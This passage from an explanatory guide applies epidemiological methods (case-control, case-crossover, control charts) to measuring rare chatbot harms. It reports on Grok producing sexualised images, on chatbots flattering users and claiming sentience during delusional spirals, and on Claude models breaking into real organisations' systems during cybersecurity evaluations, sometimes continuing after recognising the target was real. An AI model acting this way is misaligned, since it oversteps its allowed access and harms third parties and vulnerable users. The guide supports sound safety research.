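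The publishers also dispute the sample itself. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some of them after a court order to keep them
- replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, because it had deleted them or had trouble processing them
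- left conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages under-represented
- blacked out publishers' names and web addresses, which made copied passages harder to find.

Correcting for the replacements alone probably wouldn't make the behaviour common. Even if the missing tenth had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would be about 2.3 in a million. The billions of deleted conversations are more worrying, because nobody can check whether they resembled the ones that survived. Users had deleted many of them or chosen not to save them, and people may well use such chats differently.

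The period the logs cover also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copying. Investigators could not use logs made with the filter in place to measure how often ChatGPT copied articles without it.

OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief on 23 October. The court had not yet ruled, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On the evidence so far, word-for-word copying of these articles looks very rare in the saved conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users. The sample contains only consumer chats, so it can't support the same conclusion about businesses that use the models through OpenAI's API.

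### Sexualised images from Grok

Outsiders could study xAI's chatbot Grok without a court order because it posted its images publicly on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those rates give about three million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 that probably showed children.

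The main figure is based on so many finds that its margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so it could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier errors could also distort it much more. If software wrongly labelled one adult in 200 as a child, it could add about 100 false finds to the sample, so a person needs to check every flagged image.

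Conger, Freedman and Thompson published a separate estimate in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics published a third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

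| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The three shares differ mainly because they measure different things. The CCDH's definition includes ordinary swimsuit pictures and applies whether or not the person was real or had agreed, so the three million is not a count of people whom Grok undressed against their will. Even so, no plausible definition would make the behaviour rare. X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues.

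All three analyses divide by the number of images, so they can't show how often Grok refused requests. A rate per request would show this. If users had asked only for swimsuits and Grok had refused nine in ten requests, close to 100% of the images would still have been sexualised.

The analyses also cover an unusual period. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after that. A forecast based on December's requests would probably have failed, because people's requests changed suddenly. The 65% describes Grok's output during the surge, so it isn't a reliable estimate for a typical month.

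### Conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit signs, which the figure for users leaves out.

Both percentages measure P(context), how often a dangerous situation comes up. An investigator looking into a harmful reply to a suicidal user also needs to know how often ChatGPT replies badly in that situation. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut such replies by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. The fall could have been from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

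OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time in a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% of messages would not give a sound estimate of the rate of bad replies, because OpenAI deliberately chose test cases that models were likely to fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

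The figures come from OpenAI's own detection software, applied to data that outsiders can't see, and the company published percentages without the counts behind them. OpenAI says the estimates may change materially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare conversations. Human ratings are also uncertain, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Anyone reporting that ChatGPT responds badly 2% of the time would therefore need to explain who decided what counts as a bad response.

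### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's first review found that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500.

The review covered every run that met the criterion, so there is no ordinary sampling error. But the six runs made up only three incidents, because four of them affected the same organisation. In those four, Claude was attempting the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, so they are more like reruns of one context than independent events.

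To find the rate in that context, an investigator would need to know how many times Anthropic ran the exercise with the connection open. Four break-ins would be normal behaviour in that situation if there were ten such runs, but rare if there were 10,000. Anthropic's report gives only the total number of runs, which may include many in which this harm could not have occurred.

Selection affects what we can learn from the six runs about Claude's judgement. In all four runs against the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. However, any runs in which it noticed early and left the website alone would not be among the six. The other two runs involved different models, and the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that the runs were not a controlled comparison of the models.

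Besides the models' biased reasoning, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a narrow task. It also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the misconfigured connection can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic later found a fourth incident outside the original set of runs, which makes both numbers in "six in 141,006" out of date.

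Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling works well for measuring common behaviours but often misses rare ones. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance.

### Who can count

Usually only the company that runs a system can calculate its overall rate of harm, because only the company has the logs. Outsiders can do it when the outputs are public, as Grok's were on X, unless the platform stops them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch on sexual images made without consent. A count of public outputs also misses images that people make privately in Grok's app or on its website.

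Anyone can test a chatbot with their own prompts, but the results depend on the prompts they choose. In the newspaper case, OpenAI's expert asked the company's models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. The publishers' experts used special access and over 250 million prompts to try to force the models to copy, and according to OpenAI they obtained partial copies of under 2.6% of the articles. Neither result shows how often copying occurs in real use, because real users don't pick articles at random or send 250 million prompts to force copying.

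Courts can order a company to hand over its logs, but the process is slow. The publishers suing OpenAI over copyright first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It then resisted producing those, arguing in part that they were its users' private conversations. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected that objection in January 2026. He also upheld another judge's refusal to let OpenAI search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. The publishers could not have checked what such a search had missed.

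People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so the privacy concern is real, but removing private details can make the count less reliable. OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample, and a judge called the result "unusable". If the invented company's software blacked out every number in case it was a date of birth, pharmacists could no longer tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

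An investigator can often get a reliable rate without taking any conversations off the company's premises. The company gives every conversation an anonymous number, the investigator chooses numbers at random, and pharmacists bound by confidentiality read those conversations on site and take away only the counts. Because the investigator chooses the sample, the company can't steer it towards safe conversations, but it could still leave conversations off the numbered list. The investigator should therefore compare the length of the list with a total recorded for another purpose, such as the bills the company pays for running the model.

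## How can harmful cases be compared with ordinary ones?

An investigator who knows that 0.05% of conversations contain a dangerous answer still doesn't know how those conversations differ from the rest. One way to find out is a case-control study, a method epidemiologists developed to study rare diseases. The investigator collects events that ended in harm (the cases), samples events that did not (the controls), and compares how often a suspected factor appears in each group.

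### Why cases alone show so little

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. For each lung cancer patient, the interviewers looked for a control of the same sex and age group in the same hospital at about the same time. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers. That figure alone is almost no evidence against tobacco, because 622 of the 649 men in the control group also smoked.

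The evidence was in the few non-smokers, of whom there were two among the cases and 27 among the controls. The odds of smoking were therefore 647 to 2 for the cases and 622 to 27 for the controls. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that smoking was equally common in both groups. Because only two of the cases were non-smokers, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 59, but the amounts people smoked were also evidence of a link. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

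Research on the psychological harm that chatbots may cause still mostly consists of collecting cases. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of users who became convinced of outlandish beliefs, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they gave the user or the conversation grand significance. All 19 users expressed friendship towards the chatbot.

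These figures have the same weakness as the figure of 647 smokers out of 649. Chatbots may flatter everybody in more than a third of their messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative and that many of the behaviours they counted also occur in conversations without delusions. All 19 users had delusions because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of them.

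Later work on such conversations also lacks a comparison with users who came to no harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Newer chatbots still showed the worrying behaviours when they continued these conversations. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports odds ratios for 207,443 chatbot messages, all from the 19 users in the collection of Moore and colleagues. These ratios can help identify what precedes a bad message to one of these users, but not why these 19 people were harmed when others weren't.

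As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of chatbot logs that sampled ordinary conversations as controls. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face also lacked a comparison group, because their transcripts covered only agents that had used the message board. Anyone applying the method to AI therefore has to rely mainly on guidance from epidemiology.

### Building the comparison from logs

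The investigator first defines a case. For the invented chatbot, a case could be a conversation in which it recommends a dose that a pharmacist judges dangerous. Pharmacists found 225 of these among the conversations the classifier flagged. Suppose the investigator picks 60 of them at random, each with a different user.

Counting each bad message as a separate case would be a mistake, because bad messages cluster and a single disastrous conversation could supply dozens of them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports on 6,237 chatbot messages from 705 conversations. When a message contained one risk factor for psychological harm, others appeared in the same message 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would have by chance.

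The investigator next defines the population the cases came from. Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992) call this the study base in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles*. It contains everyone who would have become a case in the study if the harm had happened to them. In hospital research, it can be hard to work out who belongs to it. Mantel and Haenszel (1959) noted that the choice of controls is not obvious when a disease isn't confined to a well-defined group. A company with complete logs has an easier task because the logs list the whole population. In this example, the population is the month's 500,000 conversations about medicines, and the investigator draws 240 controls from them at random.

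Whoever records the suspected factors should not know which conversations ended badly. Doll and Hill wanted to keep their interviewers from knowing which kind of cancer a patient had, but this proved impractical. The interviewers knew it for all but 61 of 1,732 patients, and might have questioned the lung cancer patients harder about smoking. However, 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs had evidently not distorted the records.

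With logs, the investigator can shuffle the cases and controls together and cut off each transcript before the answer in question, or before a randomly chosen reply if it is a control. Doll and Hill's check also works here, because the classifier's false alarms are conversations that looked dangerous but weren't.

Suppose the investigator suspects long conversations, defined as those with more than six replies from the chatbot, and finds the following (all invented):

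| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 36 | 48 |
| Short conversations | 24 | 192 |
| Total | 60 | 240 |

The odds ratio is (36 ÷ 24) ÷ (48 ÷ 192), or 6.0. To get a 95% interval, the investigator divides and multiplies it by

exp( 1.96 × √(1/36 + 1/24 + 1/48 + 1/192) ) ≈ 1.83,

which gives a range of about 3.3 to 11. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

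The study needed only 300 conversations. At a rate of 0.05%, the investigator would have had to read about 120,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 60 dangerous ones. The statistician Jerome Cornfield described the same problem in medicine, where researchers who start with healthy people usually have to follow many of them for years because so few develop any one disease. Investigators can avoid such a large sample by starting from the cases, if someone has already found them.

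Adding controls beyond four per case usually improves precision little, as Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) note in a companion paper, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options*. With 60 controls in the same proportions, the interval here would have been about 2.7 to 14. With an unlimited number, it would still be about 3.6 to 10, because there are only 60 cases. An investigator with time to spare should look for more cases, perhaps by including another month.

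### From an odds ratio to a rate

The 60 cases make up a fifth of the 300 conversations in the study, but that fraction is meaningless as a rate because the investigator chose both numbers. The overall rate has to come from somewhere else, such as a random sample of the logs. Combining it with the study gives the rate in each kind of conversation:

**rate in long conversations = overall rate × share of cases that are long ÷ share of controls that are long**

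For long conversations, this comes to 0.05% × 60% ÷ 20%, or 0.15%. For short conversations, it is 0.05% × 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.025%. Cornfield did this calculation for smoking and lung cancer in 1951.

In a month, the company's 100,000 long conversations would produce about 150 dangerous answers, and its 400,000 short ones about 100. Limiting conversation length would therefore still leave a large share of the dangerous answers.

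The odds ratio matches the sixfold difference between the two rates only because dangerous answers are rare. If agents caused harm in 80% of runs with some hazard and 50% of runs without it, the hazard would make harm 1.6 times as likely, but the odds ratio would be 4. Wacholder and colleagues describe a variant, the case-base study, that avoids this exaggeration by sampling the comparison group from all events, including harmful ones.

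A sixfold difference could also arise because long conversations contain more answers, and so more chances for a bad one. Suppose long conversations average 12 replies about medicines and short ones average two. The risk per reply is then 0.15% ÷ 12 in long conversations and 0.025% ÷ 2 in short ones, which is 1 in 8,000 in both cases. In that case, a user who keeps asking runs a greater risk even though the chatbot's answers don't get worse as the conversation goes on.

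The investigator can test this by sampling replies instead of conversations as controls. With these averages, 60% of all replies come from long conversations, the same share as among the cases, so the odds ratio falls to 1. Measuring length only up to the reply in question also helps, because a dangerous answer may alarm the user into asking several more questions about it, which makes the conversation longer.

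### Controls from the wrong population

Case-control studies are quick and cheap, which has had both benefits and drawbacks. Researchers used them to discover that sleeping face down is dangerous for babies, but according to *Case-Control Studies*, a review of the method's history, not all investigators were as careful as Doll and Hill. Many mistakes come from how investigators choose controls.

Wacholder and colleagues give the example of male infertility. An infertile man becomes a case only if he tries to have children and seeks medical help, so a fair comparison includes only men who would have sought help if they were infertile. Otherwise, anything that makes men more likely to visit a doctor could look like a cause of infertility.

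Studies of harmed chatbot users have the same problem. People who join a study through a support group have blamed the chatbot for their distress, found the group, and agreed to share very private conversations. Randomly chosen users would differ from them in all these ways, even if the chatbot had treated everyone alike.

The error can be large. Suppose the invented company learns of dangerous answers only through a complaint button in its phone app. A third of conversations take place in the app, where 40% are long, and the rest on the website, where 10% are long. Even if length had no effect on the danger, 40% of the cases would be long, compared with 20% of controls drawn from both the app and the website. The odds ratio would be about 2.7. Investigators can avoid this error by drawing the controls from the app alone, or by searching all the logs for cases.

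Investigators can also repeat the comparison in a part of the data where the suspected bias can't arise. In Doll and Hill's study, more of the lung cancer patients than of the controls lived outside London, because people travelled to the city for specialist treatment. So Doll and Hill looked separately at the 98 cases and 98 controls from ordinary district hospitals, who all lived in or around London, and still found more smoking among the cases.

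Moore and colleagues want companies to share borderline conversations with researchers as well as confirmed cases of harm. Borderline conversations would help to identify early warning signs, but the investigator also needs ordinary conversations as controls. Many borderline conversations would share the features that the investigator suspects, so if they were the only controls, a real cause could appear equally common in the harmful and borderline groups.

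### Detection that depends on length

If a classifier is better at finding dangerous answers in long conversations than in short ones, long conversations will be over-represented among the cases, and length will look more dangerous than it is. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show how such errors can create a false pattern. They had language models label 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic or harmless, and compared the labels with those of human raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you", and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

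People say "you" more often deeper in a reply thread. Haiku's labels therefore showed the share of toxic comments rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human labels showed it falling slightly. Good overall accuracy does little to prevent such a false trend, because the result depends on where the errors occur. Yue and Vance did not find the bias when Haiku labelled conversations between people and chatbots, so there's no reason to think that "you" would mislead a classifier looking for wrong doses, but some other feature of long conversations might.

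They recommend having people label a random sample, chosen with known probabilities, and using those labels to correct the model's. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. In the invented case, the pharmacists have already removed the false alarms, so the remaining concern is dangerous conversations that the classifier missed. If it missed 25, the true odds ratio would be about 4.7 if all were short and about 7.1 if all were long, so the conclusion holds in both cases.

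The link between long conversations and dangerous answers might not hold if the cases had come from complaints. The company hears about fewer than one in 100 dangerous answers, which leaves far more room for bias. If users were twice as likely to report a dangerous answer from a long conversation than one from a short conversation, a true odds ratio of 3 would appear as 6.

Errors in recording the suspected factor can also distort the comparison. Software can count replies exactly, but deciding whether a user mentioned a missed dose takes judgement. Wacholder and colleagues work through a hypothetical study with a true odds ratio of 6. If the records correctly classify 80% of cases and every control, the estimated odds ratio is 3.2. If they correctly classify only 80% of controls too, it is 2.7. Wacholder and colleagues still recommend equally accurate records for both groups, even though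 the less accurate control records move this estimate further from the truth. Equal errors usually hide part of a real difference, but unequal errors can produce a difference where there is none.

Some factors are measured too poorly to be useful. Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to label their messages and checked a sample by hand. The model's agreement with the human majority on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A study that relied on that label could easily miss an important cause.

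### Matching on a consequence of the cause

Investigators often choose controls that resemble the cases in some respect, as Doll and Hill did with age and sex. This is called matching, and it can go wrong if the matched feature is a step between the cause and the harm. In an example from Wacholder and colleagues, oestrogen can make the lining of the womb grow too thick, and the thickened lining can become cancerous. If researchers match each cancer patient who has a thickened lining with a control who also has one, the controls will tend to have taken oestrogen too, and the drug will look safer than it is.

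Suppose long conversations are dangerous because the chatbot's software drops the oldest messages, including the one in which the patient stated their prescription, to make room for new ones. If an investigator matched each case with a control in which the software had dropped the same number of messages, the controls would also be long conversations, and the effect of length would largely disappear. Wacholder and colleagues warn that no later analysis can undo this. The safe rule is to match only on factors that were fixed before the suspected cause came into play, and to record everything else without matching on it.

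Studies of delusional users could easily make this mistake by comparing a harmed user who sent 20,000 messages with an unharmed user who sent about as many. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. If romantic talk harms people by making them use the chatbot more, matching on the total number of messages would hide much of the harm. Researchers could instead match on how much each person used the chatbot in their first week, before any romantic talk began.

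Matching can also waste information without causing bias. Smokers tend to have yellow fingers, but yellow fingers don't cause lung cancer. If a study of smoking and lung cancer matched people on yellow fingers, it would produce pairs in which both people smoked or neither did, and those pairs can't be used to measure the effect of smoking. A study of chatbot conversations' length in messages would lose information in much the same way if it matched conversations by their duration in minutes.

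### Different kinds of user

Perhaps long conversations are dangerous only because of who has them. People who take many medicines have more to ask about, and their prescriptions are also easier to get wrong. A factor like this, which is linked to both the suspected cause and the harm, is a confounder. To check for it, the investigator can split the invented data by the number of medicines each user takes:

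| Users | Long cases | Short cases | Long controls | Short controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more medicines | 30 | 10 | 24 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Fewer than five | 6 | 14 | 24 | 168 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 36 | 24 | 48 | 192 | 6.0 |

Among users with similar numbers of medicines, the odds ratio is 3.0. The other half of the apparent effect arose because people with many medicines make up two thirds of the cases but only a fifth of the controls. Mantel and Haenszel introduced the standard way to combine such groups. In each group, let a and b be the long and short cases, c and d the long and short controls, and n the total. The adjusted odds ratio is then

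sum of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ n),

which here is (30 × 24 ÷ 88 + 6 × 168 ÷ 212) ÷ (10 × 24 ÷ 88 + 14 × 24 ÷ 212), or 3.0. The interval runs from about 1.5 to 6, so long conversations still look riskier, but the evidence is weaker than it first seemed.

This adjustment works only for confounders that someone has recorded. Moore and colleagues had few formal diagnoses for their 19 participants, and only four participants gave demographic details. If lonely or unwell people talk to chatbots more and are also more prone to delusions, data like these can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of loneliness or illness.

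Even for smoking and lung cancer, individual studies disagreed widely about the strength of the link. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on 25 case-control studies with odds ratios from 0.8 to 35.4 and a combined figure of 5.43, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Seven studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time gave a combined ratio of 10.8. The link was real, but no single study was a reliable guide to its size. Unlike the smoking researchers, someone investigating a chatbot can rerun the same conversation at different lengths.

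### Using each user as their own control

In 1991 the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed the case-crossover design, which compares each person who came to harm with the same person at another time. A person's age, personality and long-term illnesses are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference between the periods.

*Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) used the design to study 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in a collision. Phone bills showed whether each driver had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash and at the same time the day before. 170 drivers had used it before the crash and 37 had used it the day before, with 13 drivers included in both counts. Drivers who did the same thing on both days provide no information about the effect of phones, which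 leaves 157 who used the phone only before the crash and 24 who used it only the day before. The estimated risk of a crash was therefore about 6.5 times as high during phone use (157 ÷ 24).

That figure was too high, because some of the drivers hadn't been on the road the day before. In a survey of 100 people, 35% had not driven during the comparison period. Redelmeier and Tibshirani corrected for this and got 4.3. Some later research put the risk from phone conversations close to that of ordinary driving, and one suggested explanation is that the early studies still hadn't corrected enough. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety organisation, avoided the problem by using video recordings of 3,593 drivers to compare the six seconds before a crash with segments of ordinary driving by the same person in similar conditions.

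For the chatbot, the investigator could compare each of the 60 dangerous conversations with an earlier one by the same user. Suppose 27 users had a long conversation when they got the dangerous answer and a short one before, and nine had the reverse (again, invented figures). The other 24 had two long or two short conversations, so they don't affect the estimate. The estimate is 27 ÷ 9, or 3.0, with an interval of about 1.4 to 6.4. This agrees with the result adjusted for the number of medicines, and comparing users with themselves also removes the influence of fixed traits that nobody recorded.

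The earlier conversation has to be one in which the same harm could have occurred. Using a conversation only about opening hours would repeat the mistake of including people who weren't driving. Ideally, the user asked about a dose both times and the same version of the chatbot answered. New users have no earlier conversations, so the method can't include them.

Temporary conditions can still distort the comparison. Redelmeier and Tibshirani point out that stress might make people both phone more and drive worse. Similarly, someone who feels ill may write long, confused messages to a chatbot on the day their question is hardest to answer.

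*Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?* (Maclure and Mittleman, 2000) explains that the method works best when the suspected factor comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is sudden. It suits a case where a chatbot gives a wrong dose, because the error occurs in a single answer and the suspected causes, such as a faulty leaflet or a long conversation, vary from day to day. It works poorly for a delusion that grows over months, because there may be no clear moment when the delusion began and no earlier period that the chatbot hadn't already influenced.

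More sudden events within those months may be suitable. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Researchers could compare what the chatbot wrote just before each message with what it wrote to the same person on other days. This comparison would not require new participants, but its result would be tentative because the messages come from at most 19 people.

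## Had the system changed before the incident?

A case-control study can miss a cause that all the conversations shared. Suppose the invented company released a new version of its chatbot on a Monday, and the patient got the dangerous advice that Thursday. If every conversation that week ran on the new version, comparing the harmful ones with the rest can't show whether the version mattered. The investigator has to compare conversations from before and after the release. The advice may turn out to be typical of a version that ran for a few days and very rare in the version before it.

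### Eleven complaints in one week

Suppose the company receives an average of four complaints a week about its answers on doses, most of them about answers that were confusing or too cautious (these figures are also invented). In the week of the overdose, it receives 11. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k complaints in a week when the average is λ:

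P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

With λ = 4, the chances of 11, 12, 13 and so on add up to about 0.3%.

A control chart applies the same reasoning to every week. The investigator plots the weekly counts in order and draws a line at the average, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, which is 4 here, so the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. The week with 11 complaints lies above it.

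*Chapter 2 Understanding SPC Charts* explains that the limits should reflect only ordinary variation, so the average has to come from ordinary weeks. If the investigator used the last ten weeks, and four of them had 11 complaints each, the average would be 6.8 and the upper limit about 14.6, so the four bad weeks would look normal.

### Seven false alarms a year

The figure of 0.3% applies to one type of complaint in one week, both chosen in advance. But suppose a team watches 50 types of complaint, each averaging four a week. It makes 2,600 checks a year and should expect about seven counts of 11 or more by chance alone. A higher threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would make the team slower to notice a real change.

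| Complaints needed for an alarm | Expected false alarms a year | Average wait before an alarm if one type doubles to eight a week |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.4 | 5 weeks |
| 13 | 0.7 | 16 weeks |
| 15 | 0.05 | 58 weeks |

Real complaints also tend to cluster, because one newspaper article can prompt several people to write in. If the weekly counts have a variance of eight instead of the four expected under the Poisson model, the chance of 11 or more complaints in a week rises to about 3%. The team could then expect about 75 false alarms a year. It can check for clustering by comparing the average and the variance of past weekly counts.

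If the model is right, 0.3% is the probability of getting 11 or more complaints when nothing has changed, not the probability that chance explains the 11 complaints. Suppose a harmful change affects this type of complaint in one week out of 100, and half of such changes produce 11 or more complaints. When 11 arrive, the probability that nothing has changed is then about 36%.

### When the suspicion and the test use the same data

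Courts have made these mistakes in murder trials. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, examines cases in which nurses or doctors came under suspicion because many of their patients had died. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a more than 93% chance that some day will have at least eight, although the chance for any one day named in advance is below 1%. Similarly, among millions of medical professionals, some will have a startling run of deaths by chance. Prosecutors then present the same run that raised suspicion as evidence against the nurse or doctor.

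In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder after hearing that the chance of so many deaths occurring during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. Critics found errors in the calculation and in how investigators had collected the data, and the true figure may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted her in 2010. Green and colleagues explain that experts who know that a suspect was on duty may be more willing to call a death suspicious, which inflates the count used to test the suspicion.

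Staff who suspect an update might also sort complaints differently depending on when they arrived. They might file "the answer about my tablets was odd" as a dosing complaint if it arrived after the update, but under "other" if it arrived before. Someone should therefore remove the dates before anyone sorts the complaints.

The investigator should also test the suspicion on data that did not prompt it. The following week's complaints are one option, because under the Poisson model a false alarm has only a 0.3% chance of repeating. The conversation logs are better, because publicity about the overdose could increase complaints even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

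### Finding the change and testing it

In another case that Green and colleagues describe, deaths appeared to rise on an English ward for newborn babies. A statistician worked out the date of the rise, and a specialist recognised it as the day the hospital's supplier of milk formula had changed. An investigator studying a chatbot can similarly estimate from the data when the harm increased, then look up that date in the change log.

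A change shortly before an incident is only weak evidence that the change caused it. If the company makes 100 changes a year at random times, there is about an 85% chance that at least one falls in the week before any given incident. The investigator has to test whether the change made a difference.

Suppose the log shows that the company shortened the system prompt halfway through the month. Pharmacists read 4,000 conversations about changing a dose, half from the two weeks before the prompt was shortened and half from the two weeks after, with the dates hidden. They find 10 dangerous answers in the first group and 30 in the second. The rate tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 1.5 to 6.

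Something else may have changed at the same time. Deaths on de Berk's ward rose after managers began moving babies with genetic birth defects there from intensive care. In the chatbot's case, a hospital might have started sending its patients to the service. A comparison group helps investigators rule out such explanations. If the company had released the new prompt in its phone app first, the website's conversations from the same weeks would show what happened without it.

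If the company still has the old version, reruns can separate the two explanations more directly. The investigator takes questions from both periods and runs all of them on both versions. The system changed if the rate of dangerous answers depends on which version replies, and the users changed if it depends on which period the questions came from.

Rerunning only the patient's own conversation may require many more tries. The new version, which gave the advice, produced six dangerous answers in 300 reruns. If the old version produced one in 300, the difference could still be luck. Even if both versions were equally dangerous, seven dangerous answers would split at least that unevenly against the new version about 6% of the time. Finding 30 dangerous answers from the new version and 5 from the old, in 1,500 reruns of each, would settle the question.

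### Charts for rare events

Ordinary control charts work badly for rare events such as confirmed overdoses. If the company receives one report a month on average, most weekly counts are zero and the upper limit is about 1.7, so two reports in one week would set off an alarm, which would happen about once a year by chance. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could never show an improvement. *Chapter 12 SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends plotting the gaps between events instead.

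A "g chart" plots the number of uses between one event and the next, and a "t chart" plots the time. The invented company averages one report in 500,000 conversations. If nothing had changed, the chance of a second report within 20,000 conversations of the first would be about 4%, by the same calculation as for reruns, so a gap that short is suggestive at most. If the third report also followed within 20,000, the chance of two such short gaps in a row without any change would be about 0.15%.

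The g chart is usually better for a chatbot because it allows for changes in use. If the number of users doubles, the average time between reports halves even if the chatbot is as safe as before, so a t chart would make the service look more dangerous. A t chart is still useful when nobody has counted the conversations. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* points out that g charts may also reveal a change sooner because they don't start afresh each month.

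*The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* give the example of a hospital project in which staff charted the days between bloodstream infections from catheters. They drew the baseline from nearly three years of records before they changed anything, so later results could not influence it.

Charts of gaps also show how long it takes to confirm that a repair worked. If the invented company corrects its prompt and then has a month without a report, it has learned little, because there was a 37% chance of that even if the correction had no effect. By the rule of three, it would have to wait three months for the chance of seeing no reports to fall to 5%.

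### A flattering update to ChatGPT

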